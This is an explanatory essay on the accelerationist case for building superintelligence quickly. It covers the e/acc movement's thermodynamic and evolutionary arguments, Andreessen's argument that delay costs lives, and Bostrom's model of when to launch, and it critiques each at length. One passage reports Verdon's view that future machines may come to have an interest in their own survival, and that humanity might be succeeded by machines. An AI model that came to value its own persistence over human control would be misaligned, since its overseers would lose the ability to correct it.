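# The accelerationists' case for building superintelligence as soon as possible

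## Who the accelerationists are and what they want

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological development, above all the development of AI. Accelerationists expect faster AI development to bring wealth, cures and knowledge sooner, and they hold that slowing it down does harm. Many of them ultimately aim for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. A nearer milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. Writers often treat the two as one because they think a machine able to do a researcher's job could soon help design a better machine.

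The view's main advocates are the effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), and the investor Marc Andreessen. The physicist Guillaume Verdon and a pseudonymous writer, Bayeslord, started e/acc online in 2022. Andreessen made his case in two essays published in 2023.

Both were pushing back against effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and against the fear, common among its members, that AI could wipe out humanity. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause work for at least six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a Center for AI Safety statement on the "risk of extinction from AI". Asparouhova (2024), in *Tech Strikes Back*, sees this as a rare case of technologists fearing their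 own invention before it had done any demonstrable harm, and e/acc as a reaction to that fear. But e/acc is almost a year older than either document, so these calls for caution can't have caused it, though they probably gave it much of its audience.

### How e/acc began

Verdon is a Canadian who worked on quantum computing and machine learning at Google X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects. In July 2026 he described how the movement began in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an episode of the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold. He said he had felt watched at Google and wanted somewhere to think aloud. He took the name Beff Jezos, a play on Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, so that anyone trying to identify him would guess he worked at Amazon.

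Early in the Covid pandemic, he and a handful of other pseudonymous users spent their nights on Twitter Spaces, a voice-chat feature, talking about where civilisation was going. Many of them worked for large technology companies too. Asparouhova reports that they complained as much about their jobs as about AI. They saw themselves as talented engineers stuck under layers of management, in a culture that taught them to be ashamed of what they built. In May 2022 the Beff Jezos account announced "effective accelerationism". Verdon later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a half-joking provocation.

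A collective blog post grew out of one of the late-night conversations. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July 2022, setting out the movement's doctrine as a list of points. Verdon says he wrote it in his last two weeks of holiday before starting a company. Its main claim is that life, intelligence and markets all come from one thermodynamic tendency, which people should help along.

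Part of this came from Nick Land, an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and did more than anyone to popularise the word "accelerationism". In its older, philosophical sense, the word covers a family of views that capitalism's own momentum can remake society, whether or not humans stay at the centre. Verdon and Bayeslord credit Land with the idea that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. Verdon still held this view in 2026, when he told Hsu that he regards capitalism as literally equivalent to an AI algorithm.

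Verdon noticed that Twitter's algorithm rewarded extremes, so he invented the Beff Jezos character to take the position furthest from the AI-safety view, whatever his own position was. The tweets are therefore a poor guide to what he believes, and the Notes and the long interviews are better. Despite their slogans, both founders have repeatedly said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which Bayeslord called valuable "reliability engineering".

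Forbes revealed in December 2023, against Verdon's will, that he was Beff Jezos. Fortune (2023) reported that few people had known until then that Beff Jezos was also the founder of Extropic, a secretive AI-hardware startup. Extropic designs chips for what Verdon calls thermodynamic computing, and he speaks of getting 10,000 times as much intelligence out of each watt. He connects the company to the doctrine by arguing that a civilisation's total intelligence is the power it commands multiplied by the intelligence it gets per watt. Extropic works on intelligence per watt and leaves power generation to others.

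### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web-browser company, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In June 2023, within weeks of the extinction statement, he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, a long reply to people who fear AI. On 16 October, Andreessen (2023) published a broader creed, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which he declares a belief in accelerationism and defines it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He insists that the creed is neither political nor utopian. Meyer (2023) disputed both claims the next day in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

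Andreessen's manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" to read, in place of footnotes. Verdon's account, @BasedBeffJezos, comes first and Bayeslord's second, perhaps because alphabetical order puts the @ sign before the letter A. The list also includes Nick Land, along with Adam Smith, Ada Lovelace and John Galt, a character in a novel. Andreessen also borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" to describe how technology and markets drive each other's growth. Land's philosophy is antihumanist, but Andreessen says the machine may be the most pro-human thing there is.

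404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes Andreessen as merely formalising a position that accounts like Verdon's had already spread. ("Decel", for decelerationist, is the movement's insult for people who want to slow down.) That seems right about the mood and the policy, but it is less accurate about the reasoning, since neither of Andreessen's essays relies on thermodynamics. He draws mostly on economists, and his argument is mostly about productivity.

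Both men stand to gain if the world takes their advice. Verdon promotes abundant machine intelligence and is building the chips for it. Andreessen's firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, according to the magazine Mother Jones, and he ends the June essay by promising to back as many AI builders as he can. These interests don't make them wrong, but Andreessen tells readers to discount AI-safety researchers' warnings because the researchers are paid to worry, and by that standard readers should discount his reassurances too.

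### Successor or tool

The two strands give incompatible accounts of what AI is. Verdon and Bayeslord think that intelligence is something matter does, and that it only happens to be biological at present. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Some in the movement, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists. They think intelligence must move into non-biological hardware to spread to the stars, and they compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

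Verdon softened this view in 2026 but did not give it up. He told Hsu that present AI systems have little or no interest in their own survival, since they start up, work from a few notes and shut down again. That may change, and he wants people to think about how human culture could accommodate machines that persist, as well as how machines could serve human wishes. He says he is at peace with the future he expects, in which some people re-engineer their genes, others merge with machines, and wholly synthetic minds exist alongside them.

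Andreessen rejects this view. In his June essay, he describes AI as "a computer program like any other", which people own and control, and which is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He makes the same point in the manifesto: "All the machines work for us." This is a substantive disagreement with Verdon, because Andreessen loses his main reassurance if machines may one day have interests of their own, and Verdon has no successor to champion if they can't.

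They also disagree about who should benefit. Verdon calls more intelligence for civilisation "the ultimate good". He measures progress by the free energy (energy available to do work) that a civilisation captures, using the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they command. He regards pleasure and pain as noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to persist, and so as bad things to maximise. Hsu asked him about someone who loves the human "ape body" and for whom nothing could make up for the end of humanity. Verdon replied that he understood the feeling, since natural selection would favour it, but that one has to step outside the game and look at the whole. His reply explains where the objection comes from but does not answer it. He does promise longer and healthier lives to people now alive, but his theory would still favour acceleration without those benefits.

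In his essays, Andreessen argues that AI will benefit people through cheaper goods, higher wages and better medicine. He calls slowing AI a "form of murder" because he thinks AI would save patients and crash victims who will otherwise die. He includes future people too, and wants the world's population to reach 50 billion and then keep growing on other planets. All the beneficiaries he imagines are human, and he would consider a future with brilliant machines but no people a failure.

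It is harder to say what Andreessen thinks should arrive soon, because neither of his essays uses the word "superintelligence". He foresees an "intelligence takeoff", but one that expands "our capabilities". He wants the United States and its allies to drive AI into the economy and society "as fast and hard as we possibly can". The nearest he comes to AGI is a thought experiment in the June essay, in which machines take over all existing human labour. Prices then fall to almost nothing, demand explodes, and entrepreneurs hire both people and AIs for new kinds of work. The result is an economic boom in which humans still own the firms and buy the goods.

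The label "advocate of superintelligence" fits Andreessen only in part. He is an accelerationist by his own definition. He opposes any limit on how fast AI develops and sets no limit on how capable it may become, so the policy he recommends would bring about superintelligence as early as possible. But he never asks for superintelligence, or considers what would follow if AI became far more capable than its owners.

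Verdon fits the label better, with two reservations. The first is that he plays down AGI as a threshold. The Notes don't use the word "superintelligence" either; they refer to higher forms of intelligence and to a "technocapital singularity" as the limit towards which everything tends. In 2026 Verdon compared AGI to the horizon of a black hole, which looks like a break in space from a distance but which someone falling in would cross without noticing. On this view, human-level AI is a boundary that humans have drawn by using themselves as the reference point, and intelligence continues beyond it. The second reservation concerns ownership. Verdon opposes a "singleton", a single dominant AI, and wants everyone to own a personal one. A reasonable summary is that he wants superhuman intelligence soon, and wants many people to own it.

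The two strands disagree sharply about who should inherit the universe, but they don't have to settle that yet. The most likely reason for their alliance is that they want the same thing from governments now. Both see markets as a kind of distributed intelligence that no central planner can match, and both want officials to leave AI developers alone.

### The movement in 2026

By 2026, some people who had followed e/acc online were calling it mostly dead. They said the label had all but vanished from Twitter and technology podcasts. Their explanation was that believing in AI no longer set a person apart once AI had become an ordinary part of working life, along with job worries and mediocre products. These impressions are plausible, but they aren't based on counts of accounts or posts.

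The leaders are still making their case in public. On 1 January 2026 Andreessen's firm reissued a conversation about the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026). In April it posted a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), in which Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In July Verdon went to Berkeley, where his opponents are based, for the Manifold interview and repeated the slogan "accelerate or die". He claimed victory on policy, "at least for now", but acknowledged that the pendulum might be swinging back. He no longer favours pure decentralisation and could now accept some regulation of AI in principle, although he thought no regulation was best for the time being and that every current proposal had the wrong scope.

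Accelerationist ideas appear to have outlived the e/acc label. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026), a critic, observes that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, sold its shares to the public in June 2026 partly on the claim that AGI or superintelligence is close. She sees behind that pitch the belief that building it as quickly as possible is a moral imperative, and she argues that such beliefs are no longer confined to the fringes of the industry. Verdon, who would disagree with her on most other points, told Hsu that Musk's pitch for the company was "straight up e/acc gospel".

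The accelerationists make three main arguments. Verdon and Bayeslord argue from physics and evolution that the universe favours the growth of intelligence and that people should help it along. Andreessen argues most bluntly that every delay leads to deaths that AI would have prevented. Both strands also argue against restraint, saying that the feared catastrophe is unlikely, that nobody could enforce a halt, or that the power to enforce one would be worse than the risk.

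## The argument from physics and evolution

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and Bayeslord make their case from physics in a long run of bullet points. Put in order, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter rearranges itself so as to draw more energy from its surroundings and to preserve and copy its own form. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
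2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
3. Life is a product of this tendency. Evolution is a special case of it, since more copies of an organism use up energy faster. Intelligence is a quicker version, because it lets organisms spot patterns that lead to resources.
4. Firms and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources in the same way. Capitalism steers resources to the useful ones, so it is a form of intelligence too.
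5. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

Verdon and Bayeslord's second argument comes from biology. They cite the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population adapts faster when its members vary more in fitness. In their view, regulators slow adaptation by suppressing variety to make society easier to control, and an adaptive society will outperform a static one in the long run.

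Only the last of the five steps is a claim about what people should do. The other four are claims about how the world works, and they depend on a small body of fairly recent physics.

### What the physics says

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's particles would look the same from outside. A gas that fills a room has far more entropy than the same gas in one corner, because its particles can be arranged in vastly more ways. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy almost never falls. At a fixed temperature, a system's free energy (the part that can do work) equals its total energy minus its temperature times its entropy. A charged battery has plenty of free energy. After it runs down and warms the room, the energy still exists but can do little work.

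In 1999 Gavin Crooks published an exact link between entropy and irreversibility in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*. In the form that *Fluctuation Theorems* (2007) gives, it reads:

P_forward(W) / P_reverse(−W) = exp[(W − ΔF)/kT]

Suppose an experimenter pulls a folded molecule open, then runs the same procedure backwards and lets it fold up again. W is the work that the pull takes, and ΔF is the difference in free energy between the open and the folded molecule. T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so kT is about the energy of one random thermal jolt. The left side compares the chance that opening the molecule takes work W with the chance that closing it gives W back. W − ΔF is the wasted work, which ends up as heat. If the pull wastes 10 kT, the forward process is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the reverse. If it wastes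 nothing, both directions are equally likely.

This exponential is probably what Verdon and Bayeslord have in mind when they write that the universe "exponentially favors" some futures. But Crooks's relation compares a process with its own reversal, and e/acc's argument requires a comparison between two different futures, such as a galaxy full of life and a dead one.

England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the same reasoning to things that copy themselves. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived a lower limit on the entropy that a replicator must produce each time it makes a copy:

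heat released (in units of kT) + change in internal entropy ≥ ln(growth rate / decay rate)

The growth rate is how often each replicator makes a copy, and the decay rate is how often a copy falls back into the ingredients it came from. If a replicator gives off 10 units of heat per copy, and its internal entropy changes by −2 because scattered ingredients end up in an orderly structure, the left side is 8. The replicator can then grow at most e^8, or about 3,000, times as fast as it decays. This is only an upper limit, and a badly built replicator could give off a thousand times as much heat without copying itself any faster.

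England says that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster, other things being equal. But it can also raise its maximum growth rate by being less durable. He compared RNA with DNA, which is much more durable, in a reaction that copies a molecule once an hour. RNA must give off at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA would have to give off 16, so it could not copy itself that fast. Here thermodynamics favors the less durable molecule, which is hard to reconcile with a universal preference for grander and smarter structures.

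Even this modest reading of the bound is in dispute. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no real replicator fits England's set-up. If single copies could revert to their ingredients at a steady rate, the ingredients would have to form new copies spontaneously at least as fast as existing copies make them, and then nothing would be replicating. Real organisms decay into waste products, by a separate process that has no fixed relation to growth. When Kolchinsky put the actual death rate of *E. coli* bacteria into the formula, it required each division to produce at least 7.6 units of entropy. England estimates that a division produces about 330 billion. The inequality therefore holds but barely constrains bacteria, and the worked example above holds only on England's definition of decay.

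### Whether matter adapts

Dissipative adaptation is a bolder idea than the bound. Nautilus' *How Do You Say "Life" in Physics?* (2016) explains it with an analogy: a person who hops over a high fence on a pogo stick can hop back, but one who uses up a jet pack's fuel getting over is stuck on the far side. Similarly, a burst of outside energy can push a group of atoms into a new shape, and if the energy then escapes as heat, the atoms can't easily return. As such changes accumulate, the matter comes to look as if something had fitted it to its energy source. England thinks this can happen without self-replication and may have made the first steps towards life easier than biologists assumed.

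Unlike Crooks's relation, this theory does compare different futures. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, the work on which Verdon and Bayeslord rely, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) asked which of two outcomes a driven system is more likely to reach. In words, their answer is:

ln(probability of A / probability of B) = difference in internal entropy + difference in ease of return + difference in average heat released − difference in fluctuations of that heat

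Ease of return makes an outcome more likely, because low barriers make travel quicker in both directions. Heat is therefore one influence among four. An outcome that releases a lot of heat can still be unlikely if the barriers to it are high or the amount of heat varies too much between paths. Perunov and colleagues state that maximising average dissipation alone does not identify the likely outcome, but the second step of the e/acc argument considers only heat.

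England has been more careful than his admirers. He warned in 2015 that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet", in a passage that a commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes. Matter may absorb a lot of energy on the way to a state that absorbs hardly any, so dissipation doesn't have to keep rising.

The evidence for dissipative adaptation is still thin. Chemists who shook a solution of peptide building blocks for days found that the shaking helped one kind of self-copying fibre compete with a kind that normally grows faster. England reads this as dissipative adaptation, but ordinary chemistry also explains it, because shaking snaps the fibres and creates more ends from which they can grow. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) reports a theoretical model in which the most adapted state was the one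 the system had absorbed the most work to reach. Jeremy Gunawardena, a systems biologist at Harvard, told Nautilus that he was "not convinced" England could skip the chemistry and derive life as a physical necessity. The hypothesis may still prove right, but it is far from being a law that fixes the direction of history.

The most detailed critique of e/acc's use of the theory is *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI-safety researchers write. The post finds no mistake in England's derivation but questions whether anyone can use it to predict where life will arise. Mercury, for example, takes in roughly as much sunlight in total as Earth does and also turns it into heat, yet nothing lives there. The difference is chemistry, which enters England's equation through terms that nobody can calculate for a whole planet.

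The theory also covers only systems that are driven by an outside source of energy and can shed heat into their surroundings. Earth, driven by the Sun, is such a system, but the universe as a whole isn't, as far as anyone knows, because there is nothing outside it to drive it. And if the universe did have the goal of producing entropy, that goal would favour black holes, which hold many orders of magnitude more entropy than all the stars. The critic imagines a civilisation that uses the whole output of the Milky Way and steers two black holes apart to save an inhabited system. Preventing that one merger would forgo more entropy than the civilisation could produce in three trillion years.

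Verdon could reply that he never meant entropy for its own sake. In the Notes, he and Bayeslord first describe civilisations as converting free energy into entropy, but when they discuss the "will of the universe", they replace entropy with "utility". This avoids the objection about black holes. But thermodynamics has no quantity called utility, so the physics no longer describes what e/acc wants to increase.

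### From a tendency to a duty

Even if the universe does favour intelligence, it doesn't follow that anyone should hurry. Thermodynamics shows which way a process can run, but not how fast. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room pressure, but it turns into graphite so slowly that a diamond ring will long outlast its owner. England's bound doesn't set a speed either, as he notes himself, because it limits only the ratio of growth to decay. A replicator that makes 3,000 copies and decays once satisfies the bound equally well whether this takes a day or a century.

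Rushing could fail by Verdon's own measure. If the goal is to maximise the free energy that civilisation captures over billions of years, building superintelligence a decade sooner gains very little, while a disaster that ended the process would lose nearly everything. Verdon could answer that machines would carry on without us, but he would then need a reason to expect the machines that survived a disaster to keep growing.

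A second objection is that an outcome the universe favours shouldn't need help. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* gives the example of someone who falls out of an aeroplane and can't choose whether to obey gravity. If people can choose between acceleration and restraint, the universe's tendency towards acceleration can't be very strong. Verdon and Bayeslord partly answer this by asking people to accelerate the process, not to create it. People are part of nature, and the tendency may operate through their efforts. But regulators' efforts are part of nature too, so physics gives no reason to side with one group over the other.

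The deepest gap in the argument is between "is" and "ought". David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that factual premises alone cannot entail a conclusion about what people should do. A reader of the Notes illustrated this in a comment with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. For most of human history, a large share of children died of natural causes, and almost nobody thinks it was wrong to reduce those deaths with medicine.

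Verdon replied to this objection on Twitter that one can derive what ought to be from thermodynamics if "ought" means what is probable, though he admitted in the same thread that he was "purposefully misconstruing" the two definitions. He also made a serious argument that people get their values from their culture, cultures compete, and the values that last are those that help the people who hold them to grow. In the long run, what people value and what physics favours should therefore converge.

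This forecast may be partly right, but predicting that people will come to hold a view doesn't give anyone a reason to hold it now. Conquering peoples have often outgrown their neighbours, and that didn't make conquest right. Verdon would do better to say that he values the growth of intelligence for its own sake, as he does when he calls it the ultimate good. Every ethical view rests on some basic value, so he is entitled to start from that one. But then physics no longer justifies his view, and someone who values human lives more has no reason to change their mind.

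### Fisher's theorem and the case against regulation

The argument from variance has a better scientific basis, because Fisher's theorem is a real result in population genetics. Fisher published it in 1930, and biologists argued for decades about what it meant. On the now standard reading, the part of the change in mean fitness due to natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. Fitness here means the rate at which a type multiplies. Additive genetic variance is the part of the variation that comes from the separate effects of genes, which parents pass on reliably.

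For example, imagine a population in which half grows by 1% a year, half grows by 3%, and offspring inherit their parents' growth rate. The average growth rate is 2%, and the variance is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. Selection therefore raises the average by 0.01 percentage points in a year, to 2.01%, because the faster kind now makes up slightly more of the population. If everyone grew at 2%, the variance would be zero and selection would not change the average.

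Verdon and Bayeslord drop the words "due to natural selection" and apply the theorem to whole economies. With those words restored, it no longer supports much of what they want from it. Mean fitness can fall even when the theorem holds, because the environment may get worse faster than selection improves the population. Fisher knew this, and he counted the progress of rival species as part of the worsening. The theorem also has nothing to do with welfare. Selection will favour the firms that grow at 3% even if they do so by poisoning a river.

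For AI, the most serious omission is irreversible loss. Selection can weed out a firm whose recklessness ruins only itself, but not a danger that would strike everyone at once. Such a danger doesn't affect which firms outgrow others until it strikes, and by then it is too late, because an extinct population has no variation left from which to recover.

What survives is a sensible argument for experiment wherever failures are small and stay local. It counts against rules that force every developer to build the same thing. It counts much less against a rule that forbids one dangerous practice and leaves a thousand other designs alone. (Verdon and Bayeslord also argue that no regulator could understand a complex economy well enough to steer it, which is a separate claim about central control.)

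### Whether the winners would be conscious

Verdon and Bayeslord give two reasons in the Notes for not minding whether future minds are biological. The first is that most free energy lies beyond the solar system, where biological bodies cannot reach it. The second is that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared "evolutionary forks from itself". That is true, but it only shows that humans are glad those forks happened. A species replaced by a fork had no reason to welcome it, and humans would be the ancestral species in a fork that led to non-biological minds.

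Both arguments also assume that someone would be there to benefit. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* raises the possibility that the best replicator is a "mindless paperclipper", a reference to the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Such a replicator could capture the free energy of a galaxy and score very highly on Verdon's scale even if nobody was left to enjoy it.

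In the Notes, Verdon and Bayeslord reply directly by supposing that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, much as water turns to ice below a certain temperature. They argue that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would then be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage, so nobody needs to worry about creating them.

They offer no evidence for this, and the physics seems unlikely to supply any. Neither Crooks's relation nor England's equations contain a term for experience, and England told Nautilus that he avoids the word "consciousness" because it is too loaded. The claim also depends on what they mean by a zombie. Philosophers usually mean a being that behaves exactly like a conscious one but feels nothing, and by definition such a being would compete equally well. If Verdon and Bayeslord mean an unconscious machine of some other design, they need to show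 that consciousness does something useful that no unconscious process could do as efficiently. That may be true in animals, but chess programs beat every human player without, as far as anyone can tell, feeling anything. A mind that used some of its energy for music or grief might well lose to one that used it all for growth.

Even if the claim were true, it would establish less than Verdon and Bayeslord need. Selection would guarantee that the winners were conscious, but not that their experiences were worth having. A conscious replicator that lived in constant fear might spread faster than a contented one. Verdon treats pleasure and pain as noisy signals of fitness, so his theory would give him no reason to prefer the contented one.

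## The argument from lives lost to delay

Andreessen's argument from lives starts from something almost everyone already values, and it doesn't depend on physics. He writes in the manifesto that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths "preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing" are "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes a passage in which he says today's medicine is in the Stone Age compared with what people and machines could achieve together.

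The argument has three premises:

1. AI would prevent certain deaths.
2. Slowing AI down lets those deaths happen.
3. Blocking a rescue is a way of killing.

Few people would deny the first premise. Whether the second is true depends on which AI is slowed down, and the third has to justify the word "murder".

### Whether delay is killing

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let them die, and blocking a rescue falls somewhere between the two. Jeff McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) discusses such cases. In one, someone jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. An enemy who pulls the net away kills the jumper, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, he lets the jumper die. Whether removing help counts as killing depends partly on who supplied it and whether it was already in place.

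By this standard, a company that holds back its own AI model at most lets people die. A government that bans somebody else's working, life-saving machine is closer to the enemy, and Andreessen has a point in that case. But his sentence is about AI that does not exist yet, and delaying that is more like slowing down research on nets. The delay could still be a terrible policy if many people died because of it and it achieved nothing, but nobody can judge that without looking at what the delay was for.

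Murder also normally requires an intent to kill or seriously injure, although some legal systems accept extreme recklessness instead. Drug regulators know that some patients will die while a trial is running, but they insist on the trial because untested drugs kill people too. An official who delays AI for a similar reason may be mistaken or even negligent without being a murderer.

Andreessen could drop the word "murder" and simply count deaths, but then he would also have to count the deaths AI could cause. Fortune asked about the lives that AI could "just as theoretically end". If people are responsible for the deaths that result from delaying a safe system, they are also responsible for those that result from rushing out an unsafe one. Andreessen denies that AI could kill everyone, but haste can also kill smaller numbers of people, for instance if a hospital relies on a diagnostic system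 before anyone has tested it properly. His point that delay can lead to deaths is still worth taking seriously, and anyone who proposes a delay should try to estimate how many people would die because of it.

### Cars, drugs and the AI that already exists

Andreessen's own examples are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, according to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*. None of these obviously requires superintelligence to prevent. Driverless cars already work, and a government could halt the training of ever larger general-purpose models without taking those cars off the road.

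Driverless cars are his best case. Waymo, Google's sister company, reported that by September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver. They had about 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. That distance is too short to show much about deaths, since American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles. But road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. If a full switch to driverless cars prevented only half of those deaths, each year of needless delay would mean about 600,000 more deaths.

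Medicine moves more slowly. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug against a disease that scars the lungs. The company went from target to molecule in about 18 months, finishing by early 2021. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), it announced that the final stage of human trials had begun. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. On that schedule, the drug will have needed about nine years of testing before most patients can get it. Better AI could help by picking molecules that are less likely to fail, but the six-month pause requested in the March 2023 open letter would hardly have changed when this drug reaches patients.

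Several journalists thought Andreessen was attacking a position nobody held. 404 Media called his argument a straw man, and Fortune asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow down AI in science and medicine. The complaint is mostly fair, because the letter calling for a pause concerned only models more powerful than GPT-4. But his argument is stronger against a long halt, since researchers also use general-purpose models, and some treatments would probably arrive later without better ones.

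### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Andreessen gives no figures for the harm that delaying superintelligence would cause. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), is the most careful attempt to estimate it. Bostrom is not an e/acc advocate. He did more than almost anyone to make human extinction a subject of academic research, and the paper surprised many people who knew his earlier work.

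About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. It may make sense to wait for a better surgeon, but not for so long that the disease kills the patient first.

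The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. (The impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist.) Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If a launch succeeds, everyone gets the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy whenever

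(1 − catastrophe probability) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any catastrophe probability below 97%.

The figure is startlingly high mainly because of the 1,400-year assumption. If superintelligence cured many diseases but did not slow ageing, so that people gained only 20 years, the limit would drop to 33%. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. The choice between building superintelligence now and never building it is also artificial. Bostrom himself writes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an indefinite worldwide ban, seem to favour building it eventually.

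### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model therefore asks when to launch. People die at a yearly rate m0 before the launch and at a much lower rate m1 after a successful one. Meanwhile, safety research reduces the catastrophe probability, p, at a continuous rate r. (An r of 0.10 means a fall of about 9.5% a year.)

If the launch waits a little longer, some people die who would have had a 1 − p chance of surviving it and living for another 1/m1 years. In return, the launch becomes safer for everyone else, and they also get the extra time before it. The costs and benefits balance when m0(1 − p) = rp + m1. So the best moment to launch comes once

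p ≤ (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

The rule follows from the formula for the best launch date in Bostrom's Appendix A, though he does not state it in this form. With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and r = 0.10, the threshold is 19.4%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes ln(0.50/0.194)/0.10, or about 9.5 years, to fall to the threshold. Bostrom's table has 9.4 years because he lets the risk fall by a full 10% a year, which makes r slightly larger.

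Some of his other results, by starting risk, are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

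Long waits make sense only when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast.

The weakest number in the model is probably m0, the annual death rate. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5%, because that gives an average of 40 more years of life. But 62 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people is a rate of only 0.76%, which he doesn't try. Using that rate in his formula lowers the threshold to about 6% and, if the risk starts at 50%, lengthens the wait to nearly 21 years. That rate is too low, though, because people now alive will die at a faster rate as they grow older, and the rate that matters is the one at launch. If it had risen to 1% by then, the threshold would be about 8% and the wait about 18 years. So a more realistic death rate nearly doubles the delay, even for someone who cares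 only about people alive today.

Those people also have conflicting interests. By the same formula, an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying each year should want a launch once the risk falls to 33%, while a 50-year-old with a 0.4% chance should wait until it falls to about 3%. Bostrom makes the same point without these figures. He adds that anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

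He then refines the model by making each extra year of life worth a little less than the one before, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the spot. He also applies a 3% discount rate to future years and assumes that life after the launch is twice as good. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8.4 years, at which point the launch still has a 21% chance of killing everyone.

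### Fast to AGI, then a pause

Bostrom suggests developing AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He reaches this by changing the model again, so that safety research goes fastest once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely. He expects this because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%. Research reduces the risk by 5% a year until AGI arrives, then at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year. In this scenario, the best plan would be to reach AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for about 16 months before launching it.

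The first half of that slogan suits Andreessen, but the pause in the second half contradicts his call to drive AI into the economy as fast as possible. The case for pausing also depends on safety research speeding up as sharply as Bostrom supposes, and his rates are illustrative rather than measured. Bostrom also observes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so the one in front could not pause alone for 16 months and stay ahead. If the pause is unlikely to happen, the case for hurrying to the point where it should begin looks much weaker.

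Bostrom warns that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He also accepts that medical progress could change the best launch date. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might be best to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most people now alive could wait that long. One commenter objected that Bostrom models every rate of safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. This seems to be a gap, because more specialised AI might help to bring one about. The more lives such AI could save, the weaker the case would be for hurrying towards superintelligence for the sake of people now alive.

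### Consent and the wish for humanity to go on

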